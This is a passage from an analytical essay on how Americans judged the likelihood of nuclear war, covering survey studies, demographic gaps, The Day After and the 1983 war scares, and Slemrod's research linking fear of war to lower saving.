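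Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick used survey experiments to investigate why few people named nuclear war as the country's most important problem. Their explanation also centered on salience. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, usually something in the news or in their own lives. Someone who thinks a nuclear war fairly likely within forty years may still answer "unemployment". The surveys of teenagers fit this account. Few of the Chicago juniors brought up nuclear war unprompted, while most of the Californian students said they were worried when they saw it on a list. Salience can also explain why the share of Americans naming war as the most urgent problem fell sharply after 1959, while Nehnevajsa's index of its likelihood hardly changed.

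The second part of Fiske's explanation was political efficacy, the belief that one's political actions can make a difference. Most people thought that nothing they did would affect the chance of war. If they were right, she argued, staying calm and inactive was not irrational, however bad the war would be.

Feeling powerless explains inaction better than it explains a lack of worry. The Californian students worried most about a parent's death, which few of them could do anything to prevent. But the study of 116 adults found more distress among people who believed that citizens could help prevent a war. Perhaps people let themselves worry when they see a use for it. Supporters of the numbing theory would expect the same correlation, since they thought that feeling powerless made people numb. Researchers would need to know whether the calm people had hidden fears to tell the two accounts apart,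 and questionnaires are poor at detecting hidden fears.

If Fiske is right, a stated probability is a real belief that the person rarely uses. Someone who has not thought about nuclear war for months has to work out an answer on the telephone, from a general impression and whatever the question suggests. That would explain why Plous could move people's estimates so easily by mentioning a high or low figure first. It would also mean that pollsters should not assume that people who give a high number are frightened, or that calm people think the risk is small.

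### High estimates with and without worry

A few people did think about nuclear war every day. Tyler and McGraw studied antinuclear activists and survivalists as well as the Chicago public. According to the Bulletin article, the activists thought war more likely than the general public did and worried about it more, but they were more likely to think people could prevent it. They blamed governments for the danger but still felt citizens had a moral duty to reduce it.

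The survivalists also thought war relatively likely, but differed from the activists on almost everything else. Activists believed that a nuclear war could be prevented but not survived, and survivalists believed the opposite. Survivalists held historical forces responsible, rather than governments or citizens. They did not report being worried and, surprisingly for people who build shelters, felt that they had little control over their lives in general. People who gave the same high probability could therefore differ in how worried they were and in whether they tried to prevent a war or prepared to survive one.

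Scott Hamilton and colleagues at Colorado State University found more combinations when they sorted people by their general outlook on the nuclear threat. Fiske describes five of the types:

| Type | Outlook | Stated chance of war | Worry or anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanticist | Human goodness will prevent war | Not given | Little |
| Hedonist | The threat justifies enjoying life now | High | Moderate |
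| Altruistic fatalist | Nobody can prevent war, so do good meanwhile | "Quite possible" | Low anxiety |
| Deterrentist | A strong arsenal prevents war | Moderate | Some |
| Disarmist | Disarmament is the way to prevent war | Not given | Highest |

The hedonists, too, gave a high estimate without great worry, though these results are preliminary and come from an unpublished manuscript. Hamilton's data also seem to conflict with Tyler and McGraw's finding that survivalists think war is probable.

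The activists come closest to vigilance, which means paying sustained attention to a threat while looking for ways to reduce it. A study of a different nuclear danger suggests that fear and vigilance can go together. *Nuclear Attitudes after Chernobyl* (Eiser, Hannover and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 840 university students in Australia, England, France, West Germany and the Netherlands, conducted in the month after the 1986 reactor accident. Students who had followed the news more closely and felt more frightened scored higher on vigilance and lower on defensive avoidance, a tendency to dodge difficult decisions. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear usually drove people into avoidance. But the students were describing their own habits, and an accident at one power plant is easier to face than the destruction of one's country.

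Vigilant people had probably thought harder about the chance of war than the average person reached by telephone, but their estimates weren't necessarily more accurate. Picturing war vividly may have raised activists' estimates, but people who already thought war likely also had more reason to become activists. Tyler and McGraw compared groups at a single point in time, so their study can't separate these explanations. Either way, anyone who learned the odds of nuclear war mainly from activists would probably have heard higher numbers than the public gave.

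### Researchers who worried

Many of the psychologists who studied nuclear fear were worried about nuclear war, and Fiske warned them about the false consensus bias, the tendency to assume that others share one's attitudes. A researcher who thinks about the bomb every day may find it hard to believe that other people don't and conclude that they are suppressing something. Fiske wrote that for the average citizen, "nuclear war, for the most part, is not on their minds". Hamilton's team had found a similar mistake within families, where college students' attitudes to nuclear war resembled what they thought their parents believed, but not what their parents did believe.

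Clinicians were especially exposed to this bias. Segal reported that all her patients had mentioned nuclear war. She wondered why other therapists reported this so rarely, and suggested that she and her colleagues paid closer attention to hidden destructiveness. Her patients may instead have talked about what interested their therapist. According to Grossmark, one therapist proposed giving patients antinuclear literature, and another proposed interpreting remarks that never mentioned nuclear war as signs of nuclear anxiety. These methods could easily create the fear that the therapists expected to find.

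Despite this bias, worried researchers could still have been right that other people were numb. Fiske thought settling the question would take in-depth interviews with representative samples, and in 1986 she knew of no such study. Researchers then published little on the subject for two decades. Kause and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024 used samples representing the general population, and just eight used validated scales to measure feelings. Interest revived around 2020, mostly among political scientists asking whether the public would approve of using nuclear weapons.

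## Differences by gender, age and politics

In the surveys Fiske reviewed, adults' expectations of nuclear war differed "surprisingly little" by age, gender, race, education, income or political ideology. Women sometimes reported more worry than men, and college students more than their parents. The most consistent difference was that, since 1949, men had accepted the use of nuclear weapons more readily than women.

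"Concern about nuclear war" can mean expecting a war, worrying about it or accepting nuclear force, so the three are easy to confuse. If women were more concerned than men in a poll, they may still not have thought war more likely.

### Men and women

The gap over force has the best documentation. Smith (1984), in *Gender and Attitudes Toward Violence*, assembled 285 results from American polls on violence of every kind, from wars and executions to spanking. Men took the more forceful side in 87 percent of them, and the average gap was about nine points. It did not vary by age or education. These are some of the results on war and nuclear weapons:

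| Date | Position | Men (%) | Women (%) | No opinion, men (%) | No opinion, women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Approve of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities | 86 | 83 | 5 | 6 |
| July 1949 | Promise never to use the atomic bomb first | 21 | 25 | Not given | Not given |
| October 1961 | Fight an all-out nuclear war rather than live under Communist rule | 87 | 75 | 9 | 18 |
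| April 1975 | Send troops if Communist-backed forces attack West Germany | 37 | 18 | 7 | 10 |
| May 1981 | Vote for nuclear disarmament in a referendum | 63 | 55 | 7 | 16 |

Much of the 1961 gap comes from women who would not choose. Among those who chose, 96 percent of men and 91 percent of women preferred to fight. In 1981 more men than women favored disarmament, but with the undecided excluded the shares were nearly the same, at 68 percent of men and 65 percent of women. Women gave no opinion more often than men in 86 percent of Smith's results, and they leaned slightly toward middle answers.

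Gallup's published figure for the chance of war includes people who chose the midpoint because they had no view. If more women than men did so, the poll could show a gap between them even if their beliefs did not differ.

Rabow and colleagues gave Newcomb's questionnaire to 288 American, British and Swedish students. Women scored higher than men on nuclear concern, nuclear fear and fear for the future, and lower on support for nuclear weapons and on denial. The lower denial score partly repeats the results on concern and fear, since Newcomb counted not worrying as a sign of denial. The differences between men and women also varied by country, so a fixed difference between the sexes can't fully explain them.

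Other studies of young people found less of a gender gap. In Toronto, girls were no more likely than boys to feel afraid almost every day. Beardslee likewise reports no gender difference between the Chicago juniors who brought up nuclear issues and their classmates. But *Development and Validation of the War Worry Scale* describes a recent survey of 500 young Italian adults in which women still worried about war more than men, by 0.59 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen woman would be more worried than a randomly chosen man about two times in three.

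The evidence conflicts on whether women expected nuclear war more than men did. Boys and girls in the Michigan surveys were almost equally likely to expect annihilation. But *The Prospect of Nuclear War* (Thompson, 1992) cites studies by Plous and by Nelson and Slem in which women thought nuclear war more likely than men did. In 1991, Thompson had Canadian soldiers and students rate the chance of nuclear war in the near, foreseeable and distant future, and women gave higher ratings for all three.

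Plous's result may not contradict Fiske's, because he surveyed more than 2,000 people, and in a sample that large even a small gap can be statistically significant. Assuming that half were women and the standard deviation of the answers was 30 points, a gap of less than three points would have passed the usual test. Thompson's results are harder to reconcile with Fiske's. A first study in 1990 had only about a hundred participants and still found that women gave higher near-term estimates. But it included only 36 women, all of them students.

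### Why women might worry more

Fiske suggested that women may simply be more willing to admit fear, because men learn not to show it. If so, men and women should differ in how much worry they report but not in the probability they state, since stating a probability doesn't require admitting fear. The Michigan figures on annihilation fit this prediction, but Thompson's don't. Perhaps some men feel that giving a high estimate would also make them sound frightened. Thompson also cites a finding by Schuman and colleagues that men were nearly twice as likely as women to deny that nuclear war was possible. This finding doesn't show whether those men were hiding fear or really thought nuclear war was impossible, because they would have given the same answer either way.

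Women may also have worried more because they trusted Reagan less. In the study of 116 adults, people who trusted political leaders were less distressed, and Smith notes that Reagan was less popular among women than among men. Comparing men and women who rated Reagan equally well would test this explanation. A November 1985 survey by ABC News/Washington Post (1985) covered Reagan's performance, the possibility of nuclear war and respondents' demographic details, so it might allow such a comparison, but a published one is hard to find.

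A sense of control poorly explains the gender gap. Several studies found more worry among people who felt able to make a difference than among those who felt helpless. Young Finns who were confident that they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no chance of change. The most fearful students in Toronto also felt more able to influence politics than the others. For control to explain the gap, women would have had to feel more powerful than men.

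In 1990 the near-term likelihood score of Thompson's soldiers was 2.7 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the students, even though the soldiers felt less control over "the system", perhaps because they are used to following orders. Thompson had expected the soldiers to be less concerned than students, but because their training would give them a stronger sense of control.

The gap in attitudes to force may be part of the explanation. Thompson reports that Silverman and Kumka argued that women saw no winners in a nuclear exchange, while men thought more about who would win. Someone who thinks a war can be won has less reason to dread it than someone who thinks it equally likely but unwinnable. Attitudes to force might also influence the estimates, since the affect heuristic implies that people who dislike nuclear weapons will judge them more dangerous.

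### Young and old

In Gallup's polls of 1983 and 1984, American teenagers looked much more pessimistic about nuclear war than adults, but Gallup asked the teenagers about their lifetime and the adults about the next ten years.

When a survey asks about the chance of nuclear war in "your lifetime", younger people should give higher answers than older people, even if they agree about the yearly risk, because they expect to have more years ahead of them. Suppose everyone believes that the chance is 1 percent a year. A 15-year-old who expects to live another 60 years should put the lifetime chance at 45 percent, and a 50-year-old who expects another 30 should put it at 26 percent.

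A question with a fixed date avoids this problem. Pew Research Center's *World War III and Nuclear Terrorism* reports that 68 percent of Americans under 30 expected a world war by 2050, compared with 58 percent of all adults. So young people can be more pessimistic about the same period. But older Americans were the most likely to expect terrorists to attack the United States with a nuclear weapon, so general pessimism among the young is unlikely to explain the difference.

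The gap in worry between students and their parents, like the one between men and women, may partly reflect how willing each group was to admit worrying. Of the Californian students, 51 percent said they had never talked to their parents about nuclear war, so they and their parents had little chance to learn of each other's worries. In Sweden, only 17 percent of teenagers thought adults were very worried, and 46 percent thought adults were hardly concerned at all. They may have been right, given how seldom American adults said they worried.

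In Thompson's first study, 3 of 33 soldiers (9.1 percent) mentioned nuclear war without prompting, compared with 12 of 65 students (18.5 percent). Military training might explain the difference, but so might age, since the soldiers were older. With samples this small, chance is also a plausible explanation. In 1991 Thompson added military reservists, many of whom were students, to help separate the effects of age and training.

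Older generations were also more willing to use force, including nuclear force. Fiske explained this by arguing that political events around adolescence shape people's attitudes for life, so a generation that grew up during the Second World War would see force differently from one that grew up during Vietnam. More recently, El Baz and Kafura found in *Generational Attitudes in a New Nuclear Age* that the two youngest adult generations were less confident that nuclear weapons are useful than Baby Boomers and Generation X were. Many of those Boomers had been the doubtful young adults of the early 1980s. Either people grow more comfortable with nuclear weapons as they age, or each generation starts out more skeptical than the last. Separate polls of young and old can't show which is true, because that requires questioning the same generation repeatedly.

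### Race and education

Black high school seniors and those not planning on college were more pessimistic than their classmates in 1982, although worry differed little by social class. Women were often more worried than men, but girls were no more likely than boys to expect annihilation. These patterns are hard to reconcile with the idea that worry produces the estimates.

Fiske's claim that race and education made little difference applies to adults. The Michigan results may differ because of the students' age or because of the question, since students in hard circumstances may have agreed with the statement about annihilation out of general pessimism.

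Distrust of the government could produce the same pattern. Few black Americans approved of Reagan in 1982, and anyone who thought him reckless had reason to expect a war. If distrust of Reagan caused the gap between black and white seniors, the gap should have been smaller under Jimmy Carter, his Democratic predecessor. A lasting difference in living conditions would have produced a gap under both presidents. The Michigan surveys covered both presidencies, so the comparison is possible in principle.

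### Party and president

For the 1980s, it is hard to find published figures that break down the expected chance of war by party or by approval of Reagan. The closest evidence is Fiske's statement that ideology made little difference. She wrote during Reagan's second term, so if people expected war mainly from presidents they opposed, liberals should have been more alarmed than conservatives. But ideology and party overlapped less then than they do now, and many Democrats were conservative.

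Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, used more than 500 surveys and found that Americans' attitudes to arms control split increasingly along party and demographic lines after the Vietnam War. This doesn't necessarily mean that the parties disagreed about the odds of war. A Republican who wanted more missiles and a Democrat who opposed them could both have put the odds at fifty-fifty while disagreeing about whether more missiles would raise or lower them.

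National totals don't show that people expected war more under one party's presidents. Nehnevajsa summarized six surveys covering 24 years and presidents of both parties, and the index of the likelihood of nuclear war stayed between 0.415 and 0.469. The share of high school seniors who expected annihilation rose steadily from 1976 to 1982, under Ford, Carter and Reagan. Within Eisenhower's presidency, Gallup's five-year figure fell from 50 to 19 percent and then rose back to 47.

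Events mattered far more. Demo Memo's *Will the U.S. Go to War?* (2019) gives results from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, on whether Americans expected to fight another world war within ten years. About 30 percent did in 1989 and 1990, under the Republican George H. W. Bush. In 2000, under the Democrat Bill Clinton, 38 percent did. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the figure was 68 percent under George W. Bush, also a Republican.

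A poll's overall result can completely hide partisanship. Suppose that 45 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans expect war under a Republican president, and that the figures switch when a Democrat takes office. If the parties are the same size, the total is 37.5 percent both times. To find out whether people expect war more when the other party holds the presidency, pollsters would have to ask the same question under presidents of both parties and report the answers by party.

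Recent polls are weak evidence that this happens. In February 2017, a month after Donald Trump took office, 88 percent of Democrats and about 40 percent of Republicans were worried about a major war within four years, according to WOOD Radio's *Nearly 2/3 of Americans Worried About Major War* (2017). With Joe Biden in office, 48 percent of Republicans and 41 percent of Democrats saw a greater chance of nuclear war than five years before, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The two polls are hard to compare because the first measured worry and the second measured a change in perceived likelihood. The second poll's starting point was early 2018, when Trump was in a standoff with North Korea. A Democrat who was already alarmed then could have been just as alarmed in 2023 and still have answered that the chance was about the same.

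### What a gap can show

Suppose that women on average put the chance of a world war within ten years at 40 percent and men at 30. Both groups are judging the same event, so at least one average must be five points or more away from the best estimate that the evidence allowed. We can't tell which one from the gap between them. If the best estimate was 35 percent, both groups were equally wrong. If it was 5 percent, the men came closer, but they were still 25 points too high, so their lower number would be poor evidence of better judgment.

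The calmer group may be wrong. If men learn to suppress fear, for example, their estimates may be too low. The group with the higher estimate might also know something the other doesn't, as when people close to a danger notice it first. Deciding which group erred requires outside evidence about the danger, or an experiment like Johnson and Tversky's, which changes people's mood while the danger stays the same.

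Disagreement within a group is usually much larger than the gap between groups. In the class of 1982, most black seniors and most white seniors did not agree that annihilation would probably happen, so knowing a student's race would not have helped anyone guess whether that student expected it.

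## Political tension, news coverage and The Day After, 1979 to 1986

Between 1979 and 1986, relations between the superpowers, media coverage of nuclear war, and how vividly people could picture such a war all changed. Each could have moved Americans' estimates of the chance of war, but they often changed together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The best opportunity to separate them came in November 1983, when ABC television showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence.

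### Tension and the polls

Powell averaged the answers to 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 on whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. He also collected the answers to a question that Time magazine's pollsters asked repeatedly, in the same words, from June 1983, which was whether people worried about nuclear war a lot, a little or not at all. The table shows some of these results, and Gallup's figure for 1986, alongside the public events of the time.

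| Date | Events | Polls |
|---|---|---|
| December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan; NATO decision on new missiles | None comparable |
| 1982 | Campaign for a nuclear freeze, with a huge march in New York in June | 40% thought nuclear war likely or inevitable (year's average) |
| March 1983 | Reagan's "evil empire" speech and plan for missile defense | 51% worried a lot (June) |
| September 1983 | Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner | 59% worried a lot (September 20–22) |
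| November 1983 | *The Day After*; new American missiles reach West Germany; Soviet negotiators leave the missile talks | 60% worried a lot (early December); 39% thought nuclear war likely or inevitable (year's average) |
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Geneva | Nearly 80% worried a lot or a little (just before the meeting) |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Reykjavik and fail to agree | 49% put a world war at even odds or more (Gallup, 1986) |

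Smith reports in *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* that Americans' opinion of the Soviet Union closely followed the worsening relations. Their expectations of war followed relations less closely. Powell's average peaked in 1982 and was a point lower in 1983, although relations got worse that year. That difference is too small to mean anything, because the average mixes questions about "the next few years" with questions about whether nuclear war would ever happen.

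Powell's lowest figure, 12.5 percent in 1986, is even less reliable. It comes from a single survey in February that asked separately about nuclear war with the Soviet Union and with China within 15 years. Since 12.5 is the average of the two answers, the Soviet figure can't have been above 25 percent. Even 25 percent would be only about half of Gallup's figure for a world war that year, and that gap is far larger than any change in Gallup's figure over these years.

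Gallup's figure fell by five or six points between the early 1980s and 1986. The decline is consistent with the easing of tension, but it rests on only three readings, and three numbers in random order would fall steadily one time in six. Three readings also can't separate the effects of the Geneva and Reykjavik summits. The rise in pessimism may have begun before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, since the share of high school seniors who expected annihilation had been growing since 1976.

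The clearest response to an event is the eight-point rise in worry after the Soviet attack on the airliner. If Time's pollsters surveyed about a thousand people each time, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points. But there is no equally well-timed question about whether people also thought war had become more likely.

### Counting the coverage

A count of articles or broadcasts can give a rough measure of how prominent an issue was. J. Polyson and colleagues counted the entries on nuclear war in the Readers' Guide, an index of American magazines, from 1945 to 1985. Fiske cites their work as evidence that the number of surveys rose and fell with public interest, but she gives no yearly figures, and published ones are hard to find.

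The number of poll questions can serve as a rough measure of news coverage, since pollsters tend to ask about whatever is in the news. Powell found seven questions from 1983 on the likelihood of nuclear war, four of them from November or later. Across all the years he studied, the correlation between the number of questions and the share of people expecting war was 0.34, which he reads as no correlation. But with at most twelve yearly figures, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the data can't rule out a moderate link.

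Fiction about nuclear war is another possible measure of public interest. A chart in *Nuke Pop* (2016) shows between 30 and 85 works a year in the 1980s, compared with 7 to 35 a year from 1946 to 1979. The count peaked in 1987, when Americans were already becoming less likely to expect a war. Books take time to write, so the count probably lags behind public interest.

The publicity about "nuclear winter" in the autumn of 1983 is more useful, because its date and content are known. On October 30 the astronomer Carl Sagan published an article in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement with about 80 million readers. He and his colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a 5,000-megaton war would cut sunlight to a few percent of normal and lower temperatures to −25°C. Sagan had hired a public relations firm to spread the findings, and he asked readers to write to Reagan and to the Soviet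 leader, Yuri Andropov.

Sagan's article gave people a reason to think nuclear war would be worse than they had thought, but little reason to think it more likely. If anything, a leader who believed him would be more reluctant to start one. Powell found no sign that Americans thought nuclear war more or less likely after the article and the film, though a small change would be easy to miss with seven differently worded questions.

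Public concern about nuclear war did rise. In a poll on December 8, 18 percent of Americans named it as the country's top concern, twice the year's average, while 52 percent named the economy. But David Rubin and Constance Cummings, whose 1989 study Powell describes, found that the television networks accepted nuclear winter uncritically and then largely ignored it. Most of the attention came from magazines, campaigners and ABC's promotion of its film.

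### Before and after the film

About 100 million people watched *The Day After* on November 20, 1983, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Freeze campaigners organized viewing parties, conservatives called the film propaganda, and psychiatrists warned people not to watch it alone. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, appeared on more than 150 television programs around the time of the broadcast.

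The broadcast gave researchers a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changed people's experience at a known time. The tightest comparison covered a single evening. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random national telephone surveys just before and just after the broadcast. The real danger of war could hardly have changed in those few hours, so any change in the answers would have come from the film or the discussion that followed it. But the first survey came after weeks of publicity, and people in the second had little time to think about the film.

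For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and questioned the same people again afterward. This shows how individuals changed, but other events between the surveys could also have affected their answers. Soviet negotiators left the missile talks three days after the broadcast, which could have raised anyone's estimate.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers helps, because both groups lived through the same news. Researchers can estimate the film's own effect by subtracting one group's change from the other's:

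effect of watching = (change among viewers) − (change among non-viewers)

If viewers' average estimate of the chance of war rose from 35 to 39 percent, and non-viewers' rose from 33 to 36, the effect of watching would be 4 − 3, or one percentage point. A researcher who surveyed people only afterward would find a gap of three points, two of which existed before the film aired.

People chose whether to watch *The Day After*, so viewers and non-viewers may have differed before it aired. In *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, people who felt more control over political events were more likely to see the film, and seeing it had no detectable effect. Non-viewers' attitudes can also change during the study. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, tested 63 students before and after the film and questioned 316 who had not seen it. Viewers became more negative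 about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favorable toward nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggests that the film's publicity had made non-viewers think about the subject too, but in less negative terms.

### More thought, bleaker images, the same odds

The film's clearest effect was that people thought more about nuclear war. Fiske, who reviewed these studies, reports that the increase faded after several weeks and appeared among viewers and non-viewers alike, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film. People also came to expect that a war would leave less food, poorer medical care, fewer survivors and less chance of rebuilding the country.

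The effects on feelings were weaker and less consistent. Some viewers worried more, especially those with less education. Both viewers and non-viewers felt more hopeless. The emotional effect lasted at least a couple of weeks. The warnings may have contributed to it, since in one experiment people who expected the film to upset them were more upset. Overpeck reports that the telephone hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

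An earlier film had produced similar results. In 1970 D. Granberg and N. Faye studied the effect of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, about the atomic bombings of Japan. According to Fiske, the film made people more anxious and less willing to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their views on nuclear policy.

Fiske concludes that *The Day After* had "essentially no impact" on the perceived likelihood of nuclear war. She cites fourteen works, most of them conference papers or unpublished manuscripts, to show that the film did not change policy preferences. She then says that perceived likelihood did not change either, but doesn't show how many of the studies measured it. Schofield and Pavelchak, whose early reports were among the fourteen, later listed changed estimates of the probability of nuclear war among the film's substantial effects. Their summary doesn't give the size or direction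 of the change. It may have been downward, since Overpeck cites a poll reported in *Time* in which more people thought nuclear war unlikely after watching.

Researchers could also have missed small changes. If they question 500 people before the film and another 500 after it, and the answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly four points. So a finding of "no impact" rules out a jump from 35 to 45 percent, but not a rise from 35 to 37.

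Even so, the results don't fit well with a simple affect account, in which people's stated probabilities mainly reflect dread. On that account, a film that made nuclear war more dreadful should have raised their estimates. The availability heuristic also predicts a rise, because a hundred million people had just seen images of missiles launching from Kansas. People who answered the question literally had less reason to change their estimates, because the film showed the consequences of a war and gave them little new information about the chance of one.

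A defender of the affect account can reply that dread had little room to grow. In Time's polls, the share of people who worried a lot was 59 percent in September and 60 percent in December. If the film did not increase national worry, the affect account predicts a flat estimate. This is a good reply to the national polls, although 60 percent still left room for worry to rise. It works less well against the studies that did find more worry and hopelessness.

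Another reply is that the publicity frightened non-viewers too, so comparing them with viewers would understate its effect. The surveys taken two weeks before the film may also have come too late to serve as a baseline, since Sagan's article had already appeared and the argument about the film had begun in October. But Powell's data for the whole of 1983, which include polls from before the publicity, show no rise in perceived likelihood either.

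Secretary of State George Shultz may also have calmed some of the viewers the film frightened. He appeared on ABC right after it to defend the government's policy, and Crossen and colleagues found that the broadcast helped President Reagan, as crises often help presidents.

A flat average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Fiske argues that salience makes people's existing reactions more extreme. If so, people who expected war may have become surer of it, while skeptics became surer that it would not happen. To check this, researchers would have to compare the spread of answers before and after the film, as well as the average.

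Reagan had watched the film in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film and the other events of that autumn led Reagan to sharply reverse his rhetoric and policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect, because Reagan went on sending missiles to Europe and sped up research on missile defense. If Craig is right, the film may have reduced the danger of war while barely changing the public's estimate of it.

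### Dangers the public could not see

Two of the most alarming events of 1983 were secret. On September 26 a Soviet satellite system signaled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a false alarm and reported it as one. Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently triggered it. The public learned of the false alarm only in the 1990s.

In early November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Overpeck writes that the Soviet military nearly mistook it for a first strike. Physics World's *The Day After 35 years later* makes the weaker claim that the Soviets suspected the exercise was a cover for preparations for war. Suspicion is common among intelligence services and falls far short of a decision to fire.

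Historians disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack. In a 1990 report that stayed secret until 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board took the scare seriously and concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was imminent. Even with many of the records open, there is no agreed measure of the danger to compare with the polls.

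The disagreement makes a large difference to the risk for 1983. If the false alarm and Able Archer each carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear war (an invented figure), the combined chance was about 2 percent, twice the yearly risk implied by the average answer in Pittsburgh. If Miles is right, Able Archer added almost nothing, and the combined chance was close to 1 percent.

Either way, the public could not respond to the false alarm or Able Archer, because it did not know about them at the time. The share of people who worried a lot rose by only one percentage point between a Time poll that ended four days before the false alarm and the next one, a month after Able Archer. It had risen by eight points after the attack on the airliner, which was public knowledge.

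Visible tension was still a useful guide to the hidden danger. A false alarm is more dangerous when each side expects the worst of the other, and Petrov's false alarm came less than four weeks after the Soviet attack on the airliner. Americans knew that their own warning system had produced false alarms in 1979 and 1980, so they had reason to suspect the Soviet system had too. A careful person could have allowed for secret scares in a ten-year estimate, but could not have known to raise the estimate on September 26.

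## Whether people who expected war saved less

People can tell a pollster that war is likely without having to act on the answer. Saving means giving up something now for the sake of a later year, so anyone who really believes that a nuclear war may end everything within a few years has a reason to save less. Someone who gives a high number only to express dread has no such reason. If people who thought war likely also saved less, that would be some evidence that they meant what they said.

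Slemrod put this idea into a standard economic model. In its simplest version a person lives for two periods and earns mostly in the first, and a nuclear war may come between them with probability p. The person chooses how much to consume in each period, C₁ and C₂, to make this sum as large as possible:

U(C₁) + β(1 − p)U(C₂)

U is the satisfaction from consumption, and β, a number below 1, represents ordinary impatience. The term 1 − p is the chance of being alive to enjoy C₂. A higher chance of war therefore has the same effect as greater impatience. It makes later consumption count for less, so the person saves less.

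In the model, war kills the person and all possible heirs, so there is no reason to save for children either. Someone who expected to survive in a ruined country might save more. In a Gallup poll of March 1963, 89 percent of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war at fifty-fifty or worse, which still left many with some hope. Slemrod also notes that people might respond by retiring earlier or building a shelter, neither of which his model covers.

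### American saving and the Clock

Slemrod had no continuous poll to draw on, so he used the Doomsday Clock as his measure of the threat. For 1948 to 1979, he estimated how the share of income saved by American households and companies varied with the Clock, after allowing for income, wealth and unemployment. A move from twelve to two minutes to midnight was associated with a saving ratio 1.7 percentage points lower. This is a large effect, since the ratio averaged 10.2 percent with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points.

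As with the Clock and the death rate, two slow trends may have coincided by chance. Saving and the Clock's minutes to midnight were both higher in the mid-1960s than in the 1950s. The errors in Slemrod's Clock equations also tended to persist from one year to the next, which is a sign of this problem. The Clock's yearly setting remained statistically significant when he corrected for the persistent errors, and also when he added the age of the population, taxes and defense spending. Its five-year average was not significant by the usual standard in either check.

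The Clock also implied that the 1970s were safer than the 1950s, yet Americans saved no more in the 1970s. Slemrod therefore multiplied the threat by the number of Soviet missiles and long-range bombers, which improved the fit. This makes sense because a bigger arsenal would kill more people. But the arsenal grew enormously over the period, so a measure built on it could reflect any other long-run change in saving. The adjustment also raises the predicted drop in the saving ratio from 0.8 points to 3.9 points for the Clock's move from nine minutes to four between 1979 and 1981.

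A more basic objection is that the Clock did not follow public opinion. Between 1951 and 1959, the public grew much less fearful of a world war. If expectations drove saving, saving should have risen a lot in those years, but Slemrod himself describes it as roughly constant until 1960. It then began to rise just as more people were expecting war again. In that decade, saving followed the Clock more closely than it followed public expectations of war, which were supposed to connect the two.

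Other studies of American saving reached similar conclusions with different measures. Slemrod's *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) added an index of press coverage of nuclear war and again found a large effect, though Slemrod did not regard his tests as conclusive. The economists Patric Hendershott and Joseph Peek tried several definitions of saving and also found that fear had reduced it. The best replication is Russett's *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings* (1994), because it used a newly compiled series of polls as well as the Clock. It found a significant negative effect "in much of the 1948-1993 era". An effect found in only some years is less convincing than one found throughout, although changes in the polls' wording could easily have hidden a real effect in the other years.

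### Twenty rich countries

Slemrod then compared twenty rich countries over 1981 to 1984, using the share of people in each who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more. He controlled for economic growth, the numbers of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions and how many older men still worked. A country where the share expecting war was ten percentage points higher saved 4.1 percentage points less of its income.

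A few countries fit the pattern well. In the United States, 54.5 percent expected war and the saving rate was 9.6 percent, while in Greece 18.2 percent expected war and the saving rate was 18.9 percent. But Sweden saved 9.5 percent, slightly less than the United States, with only 30.3 percent expecting war. Japan also fits poorly. Slemrod drew attention to its high saving and its low expectation of war in 1986, when 15 percent expected it. But in the years his regression covers, 38 percent expected war, above the average for the twenty countries, and Japan still saved 19.3 percent.

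The result depends on how the countries are weighted. Slemrod weighted them by the square root of their population, which made the United States count about 25 times as much as Luxembourg. With all countries weighted equally, the estimate fell from 4.1 points to 2.2 (a coefficient of −0.219, with a standard error of 0.200). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6.5 points less saving to 2 points more, so it includes zero.

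Weighting countries by population makes some sense, because averages from large populations tend to be less noisy. But tax laws and pension systems affect everyone in a country at once, so their influence does not average out in a bigger population. Luxembourg is also an outlier, with a saving rate of 34.5 percent when the next highest was Italy's 19.5. In Slemrod's raw figures, the correlation between saving and the expectation of war is −0.19 when countries count equally and nothing else is controlled for. Leaving out Luxembourg makes it −0.37, but with nineteen countries it would have to reach about −0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

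Slemrod's result does not depend on the United States alone, since the weighted estimate was 4.3 points without it. His 1990 version covers nineteen countries and again gives 4.1. Still, he was estimating seven numbers from about twenty cases. Without the war variable, his other factors explained saving poorly, and the results changed drastically when he used only the twelve countries of an earlier study. In 1985, Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey looked for the same connection in the national totals of several advanced countries and found no consistent relationship.

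### Comparing individuals

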